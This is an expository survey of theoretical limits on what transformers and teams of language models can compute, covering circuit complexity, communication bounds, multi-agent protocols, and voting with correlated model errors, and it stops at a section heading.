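London and Kanade proved that transformers with fixed precision and no pause tokens can compute only part of AC0, and that polynomially many pause tokens let them compute all of it. With logarithmic precision, pause tokens let them compute all of TC0. In the proof, some pause tokens stand for the gates of a circuit and others for the wires between gates. One layer copies gate values onto the wires, and the next adds them up at the following gates, so two layers simulate one level of the circuit. They also trained two-layer transformers to tell odd counts from even ones. The networks learned the task with pause tokens and appeared unable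 to learn it without them.

This fits Greenblatt's finding that filler numbers helped Gemini 3 Pro with three-hop questions. But pause tokens cannot replace depth in general. London and Kanade prove that, at fixed precision, networks with any given number of layers can do strictly less than networks with some larger number of layers, even when both get polynomially many pause tokens.

The same reasoning limits teams of models. Suppose many copies of a model read a task and exchange messages of at most 100 tokens for five rounds. Each token depends on a chain of at most about 500 earlier passes, regardless of the length of the task or the number of copies. The team is therefore still a circuit of constant depth, and if the number of copies is polynomial in the length of the task, everything the team can do lies in TC0. Adding copies within that bound doesn't change this, but more rounds or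 longer messages can.

Looping is a compromise between a fixed pass and a long chain of thought. In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal studied transformers that repeat a block of layers a number of times proportional to log n, where n is the input length. These transformers can track five cups through a sequence of any length and decide whether a path connects two points in a network. With pause tokens and a number of loops that grows as a power of log n, transformers solve exactly the problems in NC, the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of log n. For an input of a million tokens, looping log n times would take about 20 loops and looping (log n)² times about 400, while a chain of thought as long as the input would take a million steps.

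### What still separates a small model from a large one

A single small transformer can run any program included in its input if it writes out enough steps. That program could be a frontier model. Given all of the frontier model's parameters, the small model could work through the large model's arithmetic line by line and get the same answers.

Doing so would be impractically slow. A model with a trillion parameters that uses all of them for every token performs about two trillion multiplications and additions per token. A small model that wrote 100 tokens per second and did one operation per token would need more than 600 years to produce one token of the large model's answer. Its notes would also have to be almost perfect. To have a 90% chance of completing even a million steps without a mistake, it could average at most about one error per ten million steps.

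In this example, the small model's input includes the large model's parameters, which contain the knowledge and skills that make the large model useful. The theorems about chain of thought show that suitable steps exist but do not provide a substitute for those parameters, because a model must still select the right steps to write.

Any model that can write notes can gain depth, so a lack of depth cannot permanently separate weak models from strong ones. The difference must lie in stored knowledge, learned skill and efficiency. For example, a larger model may do in one pass what a smaller one does in fifty.

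### Tasks that more workers cannot shorten

Some problems seem to have no equivalent of the clerks' merging method. Suppose a host goes down a list of guests, inviting each person unless they dislike someone already invited, and we want to know whether the last person gets in. If Ann and Ben dislike each other, and so do Ben and Carla, then inviting Ann excludes Ben, which lets Carla in. A simple chain like this has a shortcut, because every other person gets in. When the dislikes form an arbitrary network, nobody knows how to find the answer without going through a large part of the list in order.

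The guest-list problem is P-complete, which means a fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in P. P and NC would then be equal, and most experts believe they are different. Linear programming (maximising a quantity such as profit subject to linear limits) and working out the output of a given circuit are also P-complete.

If P differs from NC, no team with polynomially many pieces can reduce the number of rounds for such a problem to a power of log n. Smaller savings may still be possible, such as from a million rounds to a thousand. The assumption also does not rule out shortcuts for teams of exponential size, but those would be too large to build.

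This limit also applies to a frontier model. In a single pass it too works in constant depth, so it would fail on long guest lists unless it wrote out its decisions one by one. Each decision only requires looking up one person's dislikes and comparing them with the invitations so far. A small model could do that, and a chain of small models could pass the list along. The task needs one long computation but no large model, so a team of smaller models would mostly lose time.

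### What each claim rests on

Some of these results are proved unconditionally, while others depend on unproved assumptions. One assumption behind some earlier results about transformers was disproved in October 2026.

| Claim | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A forward pass lies in TC0 | none | proved |
| With polynomially many written steps, transformers solve exactly the problems in P | none | proved |
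| With fixed precision, one pass cannot tell odd from even counts on long inputs | none | proved |
| With logarithmic precision, one pass cannot follow five cups on long inputs | TC0 ≠ NC1 | open |
| Polynomially many pieces cannot solve a P-complete problem in a number of rounds bounded by a power of log n | P ≠ NC | open |
| No algorithm approximates attention in much less than quadratic time | Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis | assumption refuted, claim open |

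Nobody has proved that TC0 differs from P. If they were equal, written steps would save computation but would not let transformers solve any new kind of problem, at least at logarithmic precision. Chen, Peng and Wu avoided relying on unproven assumptions like this one by measuring how much information attention can carry. Arunachalam and colleagues credit them with the first unconditional limits at higher than constant precision.

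Whether TC0 equals NC1 is almost certainly still an open question. It was open in July 2026, when Krishnan and Mossel wrote their paper. On October 6, OpenAI released AI-written solutions to 372 open problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow picked out three from computer science in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), and none concerns threshold circuits. His later posts, up to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on December 3, do not mention a separation either, although it would have been one of the field's main results of the year.

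Proving that TC0 and NC1 differ might need only a small numerical improvement on known bounds. Eric Allender and Michal Koucký showed in 2010 that it would be enough to prove that circuits for an NC1-complete problem such as the cup task need at least n^1.01 wires at every constant depth. Their argument starts by supposing that TC0 circuits with n³ wires could follow n shuffles. Splitting the sequence into blocks of n^0.1 shuffles and merging the results in ten stages would then reduce the number of wires to about n^1.2. Smaller blocks would bring the exponent as close to 1 as desired, though the depth would be larger but still constant. So if TC0 = NC1, no fixed exponent above 1 can be a lower bound at every depth. Known bounds exceed n at every depth, but the exponent shrinks towards 1 as the depth grows.

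Even such small improvements have proved very difficult. For threshold circuits with two layers, the best lower bounds stayed below n² gates for a decade, until Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) proved a higher one in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*. For ordinary circuits of two-input gates, WATTBA's *AI-bewijs van OpenAI bevat mogelijk ongemerkt antwoord op vraag* (2026), a Dutch news report, describes a proof that the number of gates needed to find duplicates in a list grows slightly faster than the input. The computer scientist Or Zamir noticed this result inside a longer OpenAI proof about multiplying matrices. This bound does not separate TC0 from NC1, because a TC0 circuit can find duplicates by comparing all pairs at once.

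The pseudorandom functions that obstruct stronger depth separations are an obstacle here too. Krishnan and Mossel explain that these functions rule out any "natural" proof, a category that covers most classical arguments about circuits. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a separation for circuits that add and multiply numbers. That result leaves open whether TC0 equals NC1, but Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, suggests that its proofs avoid this obstacle by diagonalisation, which means constructing a function that differs from every function in a given class. A similar argument might one day work for threshold circuits.

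### The refuted hypothesis and the price of attention

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three variables. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c > 0 is a constant. The stronger version, SETH, states that as the number of variables per condition grows, no algorithm remains substantially faster than trying all 2^n choices.

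OpenAI refuted both in October 2026. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, its algorithm takes about

2^(O(n·log log n / √(log n)))

steps, multiplied by a polynomial. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to contradict the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. The practical effect is nil so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries all possibilities on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

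For the theory of transformers, the loss concerns the time needed to compute attention. The standard method compares each token with every earlier token, so a text of 100,000 tokens requires about five billion comparisons. Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved in 2023 that, if SETH holds, no algorithm can approximate attention in substantially less than quadratic time once the numbers in its vectors exceed roughly √(log n), where n is the number of tokens. For smaller numbers, they gave an algorithm that runs in almost linear time. Their lower bound has lost its support, but the algorithm still works because it doesn't depend on SETH.

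The lower bound may still be true because, as Fortnow notes, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. One of the consequences here concerns the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to find two vectors in a list whose dot product is zero. Nobody has found a much faster algorithm for it. Researchers can instead assume that this problem is hard and derive many of the old results from that.

The answer affects how much computation a team of models can save by dividing a long text. Ten models that each read 10,000 tokens make about 500 million comparisons together, a tenth of what one model makes when it reads all 100,000. If attention must stay quadratic, this saving grows with the number of models, although they never compare tokens in different parts of the text. If someone finds an almost linear method that works for numbers of every size, one model could read the whole text with about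 the same computation, and teams would lose this advantage.

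## Theorems on communication: what dividing the work costs

When several models divide a long text, none of them compares tokens in different parts of it, so they must exchange messages to work out anything that depends on two parts. Communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how many bits those messages need. In its simplest setting, Alice holds one half of the input, Bob holds the other half, and they want to answer a question about the whole. Both can compute as much as they like, and only the bits they exchange count.

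The amount of communication needed differs enormously between questions. If Bob wants to know whether his and Alice's combined two million bits contain an odd number of 1s, Alice only has to send him one bit, 1 if her half has an odd number of 1s and 0 if it has an even number. If he wants to know with certainty whether her million bits are identical to his, she may have to send all of them. If her message were shorter, at least two of her possible strings would produce the same message, and Bob could not tell which one she holds. Letting Bob reply does not reduce the number of bits they may have to exchange.

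The number of messages can matter as much as the number of bits. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a table of a billion entries. Each entry in Alice's table gives a position in Bob's, and each entry in Bob's gives a position in Alice's. They can follow this chain for eleven lookups by exchanging eleven 30-bit messages. With only ten messages, they would need tens of thousands of bits, even if a third of the answers may be wrong, according to a bound quoted in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024).

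### What one attention layer can carry

Peng and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to find a task that a single transformer layer cannot do. The prompt lists the mother of each person, then the profession of each person, and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. Answering means composing two functions, each defined on n items. Three numbers describe the layer. H is the number of attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention mechanism that run in parallel. Each head outputs d numbers for each token, and each number has p bits. The theorem states that the layer must get some of these questions wrong whenever

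H(d + 1)p < n log n,

where the logarithm is to base 2.

The proof involves three people. Faye has the list of professions, Grace has the list of mothers, and Xavier has to name the profession of John's mother. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace tells Xavier who John's mother is. Faye does not know who that is, so her message has to cover everyone. There are n^n possible lists of professions, and it takes n log n bits to specify one of them. If Faye sends fewer bits, two different lists produce the same message. These lists differ in at least one person's profession, and if that person is John's mother, Xavier cannot know the answer.

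An attention layer gives Xavier no more than this. Each head computes a weighted average over all the tokens, which is a sum of weighted vectors divided by the sum of the weights. The average therefore splits into

(F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′),

where F and F′ come from Faye's tokens, G and G′ from Grace's, and X and X′ from Xavier's. F consists of d numbers and F′ is a single number, so Faye can hand over her share of all H heads in H(d + 1)p bits. If the layer always answered correctly, Xavier could too, with fewer than n log n bits from Faye, which is impossible.

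For a layer with 100 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, Faye's share is 206,400 bits. The theorem then applies to lists of more than about 15,000 people. If the lists are random and have 30,000 entries, the layer gets at least 18% of the questions wrong. The theorem's lower bound on the error rate never exceeds a third, however long the lists are.

Peng and colleagues point out that their bound probably overstates what a layer can do. It allows Faye to compress her list as well as possible, whereas a real head only adds up weighted vectors, so real layers may fail on much shorter lists. However, the bound holds only for a single layer. With two layers, the first can fetch the name of John's mother and the second can look up her profession. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024)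 proves that a second layer also helps with comparing two strings. A one-layer transformer needs a size proportional to the length of the strings, while the size of a two-layer one only has to grow with a power of the logarithm of that length.

Chain of thought also avoids the bound, because the model can write down the mother's name before looking for her profession. But Peng and colleagues prove that, for long chains of functions, the number of steps a one-layer model must write grows at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)).

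### Any fixed number of layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the result to models with any fixed number of layers L. The model's task is to compose L functions, which Arunachalam and colleagues describe as repeated lookup in a series of lists, in which the entry found in one list determines where to look in the next. In most steps, the position also depends on a detail that appears only in the question. The text gives the lists in reverse order of use, followed by the question.

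This order is hard for common language models because they are decoders, in which each token attends only to earlier tokens. The model has to process the last list it will need without any information about the question or the other lists.

To turn this into a proof, Chen and colleagues defined the autoregressive communication model. Each player holds one stretch of the text, and the players play one round for each layer of the transformer. In each round, every player sends all their information to the players with earlier text. The replies may contain at most 2Hdp bits for each token in the sender's stretch. The sender remembers the replies, but the players who gave them forget what they were sent, just as an earlier token in a decoder never receives information from a later one. After L rounds, the player with the question has to answer it.

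The proof repeats Faye's argument once per round. It shows that after each round, many possible contents of the earlier lists would have produced the same replies so far, and the lookups can still lead to many different places. After L rounds, the player with the question cannot distinguish between many versions of the final list. At least two of these versions differ at an entry the lookups might reach, so the player gives a wrong answer for one of them.

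The result needs no unproved assumption, unlike the claim that one pass cannot follow five cups, which assumes that TC0 and NC1 are different. If tokens could also attend to later tokens, as they do in an encoder, a bound this strong would imply limits on threshold circuits that nobody knows how to prove. The proof avoids this obstacle by using the fact that decoders cannot look ahead. Looking ahead does help with this task, because an encoder can do it with a number of layers proportional to log L.

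The task also becomes easy for a decoder with one additional layer, or for a one-layer decoder that uses a chain of thought with L steps. A team could likewise solve it by passing on one short result after each lookup. The task therefore requires several steps in sequence but not a large model.

The theorem only applies to extremely long inputs. It proves that a model will fail if its Hdp is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where n is the length of the text and L is the number of layers. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so for a model with an Hdp of about 200,000, the theorem guarantees failure only on texts longer than about 10^1,360 tokens. The result settles a question of principle but does not show at what lengths real models fail.

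### A formal model of a team

So far the messages have been activations inside one network. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues apply similar arguments to teams that exchange text. In their model, a program splits an input of N tokens into w equal segments and gives one to each piece. All pieces run the same transformer, whose number of layers and heads stays fixed as the input grows. At every step, a piece writes a token for itself, sends a token to one or all of the other pieces, or receives a token and adds it to its context. A longer message takes several steps. One piece is the manager, and the last token it writes is the team's answer.

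Total work in this model is the number of tokens that the pieces write or receive, so reading the original input doesn't count. A team saves little total work, because a single model can imitate it by alternately writing the name of a piece and the token that piece would have produced next. The single model therefore writes about two tokens for each token in the team's run. When it writes a piece's token, its attention skips everything that piece would not have seen.

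This also limits how much time a team can save. Since w pieces can handle at most w tokens per step, the number of steps is at least the total work divided by w. At best, 100 pieces finish in about a hundredth of the time one piece needs.

Any such saving requires communication that grows with the task. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that if a team can always manage with a fixed number of messages, however long the input and however many pieces share it, then one model can do the task in a fixed number of steps. The argument runs as follows:

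1. Since the number of messages stays fixed for any number of pieces, the team can have as many pieces as there are tokens. Each piece then holds a single token.
2. A piece with one token and a few messages has only a limited number of things to do, and a transformer can have all of them built in.
3. A single model with a few more layers can do this work for all the pieces at once, as it reads the text. At each position, it computes what the piece with that token would do and marks the places where a piece would send a message.
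4. The model then writes out the messages one by one and updates the pieces that receive them. Because the number of messages is fixed, so is the number of steps.

In such a task there was no long sequence of steps for the team to shorten.

### Recall, state tracking and k-hop questions

Three tasks show which combinations remain possible: recall, k-hop questions and state tracking. In recall, the team has to find one entry in a long list. State tracking includes following cups and telling whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The table gives the costs for w pieces and an input of length N, ignoring constant factors.

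| Task | Total work | Depth | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | w | constant | constant |
| State tracking | N | N/w + log w | w |
| k-hop question | w·k | k | k |

For recall, each model searches its own stretch of the text, and the one that finds the entry reports it. The team can handle a longer text than one model could, with almost no extra work, but it is no faster. For state tracking, the team merges notes in pairs, as the clerks did with the cups. Every model must send at least one message because every stretch affects the result.

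Suppose a team of 100 pieces has to find out whether a million-token string contains an odd number of 1s. Each piece processes 10,000 tokens, and merging the results takes about seven more rounds. The team needs about 10,000 steps instead of a million, and about 100 messages. With 10,000 pieces, it would need only slightly more than 100 steps, but 10,000 messages.

A ten-hop question on the same input takes about ten rounds with one piece or with 100. As with the three clerks and Ann's boss, the extra pieces only add work, raising the number of searches from ten to 1,000. The paper's protocol needs these ten rounds, but ten is not a proven minimum. The lower bound on depth is lower by a factor of log(N + k), or about 20 here, although the results on Alice and Bob's alternating lookups suggest that little time can be saved when the tables are large.

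The proof that k-hop questions need about k messages uses the five cups again. Suppose one piece has the odd-numbered shuffles and another has the even-numbered ones. The amount they must exchange then grows in proportion to the number of shuffles. But if each piece has one unbroken half of the sequence, a single five-digit note is enough. How much a team must communicate can therefore depend on how the input is divided, even when the task stays the same.

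### What these results assume

The model assumes hard attention, in which each head reads only the highest-scoring position. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues show that this covers ordinary transformers if the precision of their numbers stays fixed as the text grows. If precision instead grows with the logarithm of the text's length, a head can average over the whole text and so count the 1s in one pass. The saving from a million steps to 10,000 therefore applies only to models that cannot count this way.

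The other main assumption is that the pieces hold separate, equally long stretches of the input. This excludes debates and votes, in which every piece reads everything. A separate theorem shows that votes help little when no single voter has enough steps. If each voter may write only a number of tokens proportional to log N, the number of voters needed to always tell odd from even grows almost exponentially with N. A team that merges notes needs only N pieces and about as many steps as each voter takes.

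The theorems also assume that no piece makes mistakes. When a team merges results for odd and even, one mistake anywhere reverses the final answer, and a second mistake reverses it back. If each of M merging steps goes wrong independently with probability ε, the probability of a wrong final answer is

(1 − (1 − 2ε)^M) / 2.

Merging 512 bits in pairs takes 511 steps. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, the team is wrong 32% of the time. Merging in groups of eight takes 73 steps and lowers the team's error rate to about 7%, provided the larger groups do not cause more mistakes per step.

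### Tests on language models

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested their protocols mainly on two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each copy its role in a prompt, and a fixed program passed messages between the copies. They compared each team with a vote among eight copies of the same model, each of which read the whole input.

In one recall test, the 8B model had to find a sentence about San Francisco hidden in a long collection of essays. The vote became less accurate as the text grew, while the team did about equally well at every length. When the 70B model had to look up a value in a list of pairs, the team didn't help on lists of 64 to 512 pairs but did on longer ones.

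The odd-or-even experiments used strings of 16 to 512 bits and merged results in groups of four. This did better than the vote, especially on long strings. The longest chain of tokens became shorter as the number of messages rose, roughly as the theory predicts. With very many messages, the chain grew slightly again because the models kept repeating the question and explaining the procedure.

The k-hop questions had four to 20 hops and up to 500 facts, with 20 per worker. A manager that asked the workers one question at a time usually beat the vote, and its lead grew with the number of hops. On some four-hop questions the vote did better. The researchers suggest that the risk that one of the rounds would fail outweighed the advantage of searching shorter lists.

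These results support the theory's account of how the overhead of dividing work grows. They do not show that a team can match a stronger model, because the experiments only compared copies of the same model, and the researchers divided the tasks themselves. The experiments also left out reasoning models, whose long hidden chains of thought would have made the steps hard to count.

### Long computations in little memory

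A computer's memory can also be treated as a message from the earlier part of a computation to the later part. Bhattamishra and colleagues apply this idea to recurrent networks, which read a text once and keep only a memory of fixed size. Alice runs the network on the first part of the text and sends its memory to Bob, who continues from there. If the network must report the token at any requested position, that memory has to carry all of Alice's text, so its size must grow in proportion to the length of the text.

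A computer needs much less memory if it can redo earlier steps. Computational Complexity's *You Need Much Less Memory than Time* (2025) explains that a program can reuse memory but not time. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that any computation of t steps can run in about √(t log t) memory. The best known figure since the 1970s had been about t/log t. Ignoring constants, a trillion-step computation would need about 6 million memory cells instead of 25 billion.

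The method cuts the computation into blocks of b steps. In one block, the machine can read and change only a few stretches of its memory, each about b cells long. The result of a block therefore depends on the results of only a few earlier blocks, which depend on a few others. These dependencies form a tree with about t/b levels and the final result at the top.

Working through the tree in the obvious way would save nothing, because storing b cells for each of t/b levels takes t cells. Williams relies instead on an algorithm that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024. It replaces each block's function with a polynomial, which lets it use the same b cells again at every level. It then needs only about log b extra cells per level to keep its place, so the total is

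b + (t/b)·log b.

Larger blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. The two balance when b is about √(t log t).

In principle, then, a team could divide a very long computation among pieces with little memory, giving each piece one block at a time. The theorem doesn't count the input as memory, and the input stays readable throughout. A team that redid a frontier model's computation this way would still need access to all of the model's parameters.

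The proof applies to multitape Turing machines, which move through their memory one cell at a time. It also covers computers that can jump to any cell, if the order of the jumps is easy to work out in advance. In *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*, Williams (2026) announces joint work with Danil Sibgatullin that extends the result beyond multitape machines.

The method is extremely slow because it recomputes the same blocks many times, and evaluating the polynomial for a single block takes a number of steps exponential in b. For the trillion-step computation, b is about 6 million, and the number of steps for one block would have nearly two million digits. Williams leaves open whether a method with somewhat more memory could avoid most of this slowdown.

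## Voting, boosting and checking: strong results from unreliable parts

Most of the theorems so far assume that no piece makes mistakes, but language models do, and even rare mistakes can ruin a long computation. A team of models can outperform its members by voting, by training new members on the cases that earlier ones got wrong, or by producing many attempts and having a checker pick one. Theorems support all three methods, but only under conditions that language models often fail to meet.

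### Voting with parts that fail

The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority vote between two options becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, provided that each voter is right with the same probability p above ½ and their mistakes are independent. With p = 0.7, a majority of three voters is right 78% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right more than 99.99% of the time. If p is below ½, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

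Condorcet took for granted that someone counts the votes correctly. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, studied machines in which the vote counters fail too. His basic part, the majority organ, has three inputs and outputs the signal that at least two of them carry. Suppose each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the organ itself malfunctions with probability ε. At least two inputs are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, so the output is wrong with probability

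η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With perfect organs, one vote reduces an error rate of 10% to 2.8%, and a second vote reduces that to 0.2%. With organs that fail 8% of the time, the error rate settles just above 10%, however many votes follow. If the organs fail at least one time in six, the error rate drifts towards 50% and the signal is eventually lost.

The formula applies only when the three inputs should all carry the same signal. In most machines they carry different signals, so von Neumann's first design used three copies of every part and took a vote after each level. This works if ε is below 0.73%, but each extra level triples the number of organs. A computation 160 levels deep would need about 2 × 10^76 organs, more than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe.

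His second design carries each signal on a bundle of lines. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its lines are active and "no" if at most 7% are. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the lines at random, to keep their errors independent, and brings the bundle closer to unanimity. For organs that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines gives an unusable result in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 20,000 lines does so in fewer than one in 10^18. The larger bundle needs about 60,000 times as many organs as the original machine but only about three times the depth. If the organs fail more than 1.07% of the time, no bundle size makes the machine reliable.

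### The edge that boosting needs

Voting cannot correct cases that most voters get wrong. Boosting deals with them by training new voters on those cases. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, starts from a weak learner, a training procedure whose rules answer yes-or-no questions only slightly better than guessing. He proved that such a learner can be used to reach any desired accuracy, in four steps:

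1. Train a first rule on ordinary examples.
2. Train a second rule on a mixture of examples that the first rule gets right exactly half the time.
3. Train a third rule only on examples where the first two disagree.
4. Answer new questions by a majority vote of the three rules.

If each rule has an error rate of at most a on its own examples, the vote has an error rate of at most 3a² − 2a³. This is von Neumann's formula for a perfect organ, but here the way the examples are chosen removes the need for the three rules to make independent mistakes. Three rules with 40% error give a vote with 35% error, and the procedure can treat each trio as a single rule and repeat. Six levels reduce the error to about 0.2%, using up to 729 rules.

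The theorem requires the weak learner to beat guessing on every possible weighting of the cases, including those that put all the weight on the hardest ones. Suppose a model knows the answer to 20% of yes-or-no questions and guesses on the rest, so it scores 60% on average. As boosting shifts the weight to the questions it guesses on, its advantage over guessing disappears, and no combination of such models scores above 60% on average.

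Schapire also states the theorem in reverse. If no efficient method can learn a class of problems to 99.9% accuracy, then for some weighting of the cases no efficient method does even slightly better than guessing. A weaker model's score on the cases that the rest of a team gets wrong is therefore a much better guide to what it can add than its average score.

Boosting also needs labelled examples and new training, so it cannot improve a vote among copies of one finished model. A boosted team is still an ensemble, so the earlier limits on replacing depth with width apply.

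### First to lead by k votes

A vote of fixed size spends as much on easy questions as on hard ones. A more economical rule keeps drawing answers until one of them leads by k votes. Suppose there are two possible answers and each draw is right with probability p, independently of the others. If the right answer wins after r wrong votes, it has r + k votes, and that exact sequence has probability p^(r+k)·(1 − p)^r. Exchanging right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^(r+k)·p^r. The first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. Since this ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, it is also the ratio between the total chances of a right and a wrong result. The chance of a right result is therefore

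1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The table applies this to a task with 1,048,575 steps that fails if any step is wrong.

| Chance p that one answer is right | Required lead k | Chance that the whole run fails | Average answers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | no vote | practically 100% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 20% | 9 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.3% | 11 |
| 0.999 | 2 | 65% | 2 |
| 0.999 | 3 | 0.1% | 3 |
| 0.51 | 495 | 0.3% | about 25,000 |
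| 0.5 | any | practically 100% | k² |

If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.9, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes a wrong result about nine times less likely. A task nine times as long therefore needs a lead only one vote larger to be equally reliable. The number of votes needed rises steeply as p approaches one half, where voting no longer improves accuracy.

### A million steps without an error

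Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this rule on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

The MAKER system used a separate model call for every vote on every move. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it where it was. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, and both went into the prompt for the following step.

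To choose a model, the researchers measured error rates on a sample of steps and estimated the cost of the whole run. Among the proprietary models, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, and GPT-4.1 nano had the cheapest tokens. But GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, had a projected cost thousands of dollars less than any other proprietary model. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but its provider's service was less reliable.

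The run used GPT-4.1 mini with k = 3 and solved the puzzle without an error. Each step needed at least three answers, so the run took over three million calls. The shortest answer in the first round was 256 tokens long, and three million answers of that length would total about 800 million tokens.

MAKER discarded every answer that was longer than 750 tokens or not in the required format. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Bad formatting was also a sign of confused reasoning. When the researchers used a program to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps.

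Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. In two of the wrong answers the paper prints, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk and chose the same illegal move. But the answers gave different resulting positions, so they counted as separate candidates and split the vote for that move.

The paper calls the result a "multi-agent advantage", a solution that a single-agent system cannot produce. The comparison is with one model that writes out all the moves in a single answer without tools. In mid-2025 tests, leading models mostly failed at this with more than five or six disks. But all of MAKER's agents were the same model, so one model in a loop, with a program to count the votes, would get the same result. The advantage came from short prompts and from voting on every step.

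Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the decomposition and the strategy, and they acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle. They distinguish insight (finding a plan) from execution (carrying it out), and their main experiment tests only execution. The experiment is good evidence that a small model can carry out a very long computation once someone has divided it into easy steps, but it provides none about tasks where finding the steps is the hard part.

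A smaller experiment in the same paper began to address this. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to divide a multiplication into two simpler problems, voted on the proposals and repeated the process on the parts. With enough votes, they solved all the test problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. However, multiplication has well-known decompositions that a model could have learned in training.

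### When the voters share a mistake

Errors in the Hanoi task were close to independent. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 steps, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same step wrong in both. On most tasks, however, many models get some of the same questions wrong.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of cases on which a typical voter is right less than half the time. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on nine-tenths of yes-or-no questions and 30% of the time on the rest. One copy scores 88.5% overall. A very large vote scores 90%, because it gets all of the first group right but its accuracy on the second group falls from 30% to zero. In a million-step task, one step that the model usually gets wrong would be enough to ruin the run, and a larger k would make that failure more certain.

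Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on the other, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes, but accurate models had especially similar errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

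Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree often even if their mistakes have nothing in common. The measure is therefore

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Observed agreement takes into account the probability that each model gives to every option. Across 130 models, this similarity increased with capability, even though the comparison included only models from different developers. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend.

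These models date from early 2025 or before, but newer work has found the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Statisticians express such overlap as an effective number of votes. If n voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their vote is about as informative as

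n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. However large n becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven model families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39 on the main dataset, so nine votes were worth about 2.2. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

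Better ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. The right answer in this study was the majority opinion of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "mistakes" may be reasonable minority readings. But the effective number of votes was also about two on a separate task in which models compared two answers.

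Repeated attempts by one model have the same weakness. In an example from *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent votes. The study prescribed different strategies, such as working backwards, to make the attempts more varied, but this did not solve the problem.

The best voting rule can also change when models share errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 models on four tasks to predict which voting threshold would minimize losses. That threshold depended on how the models' errors overlapped and on whether a wrong acceptance was worse than a wrong rejection.

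### Many attempts and a perfect checker

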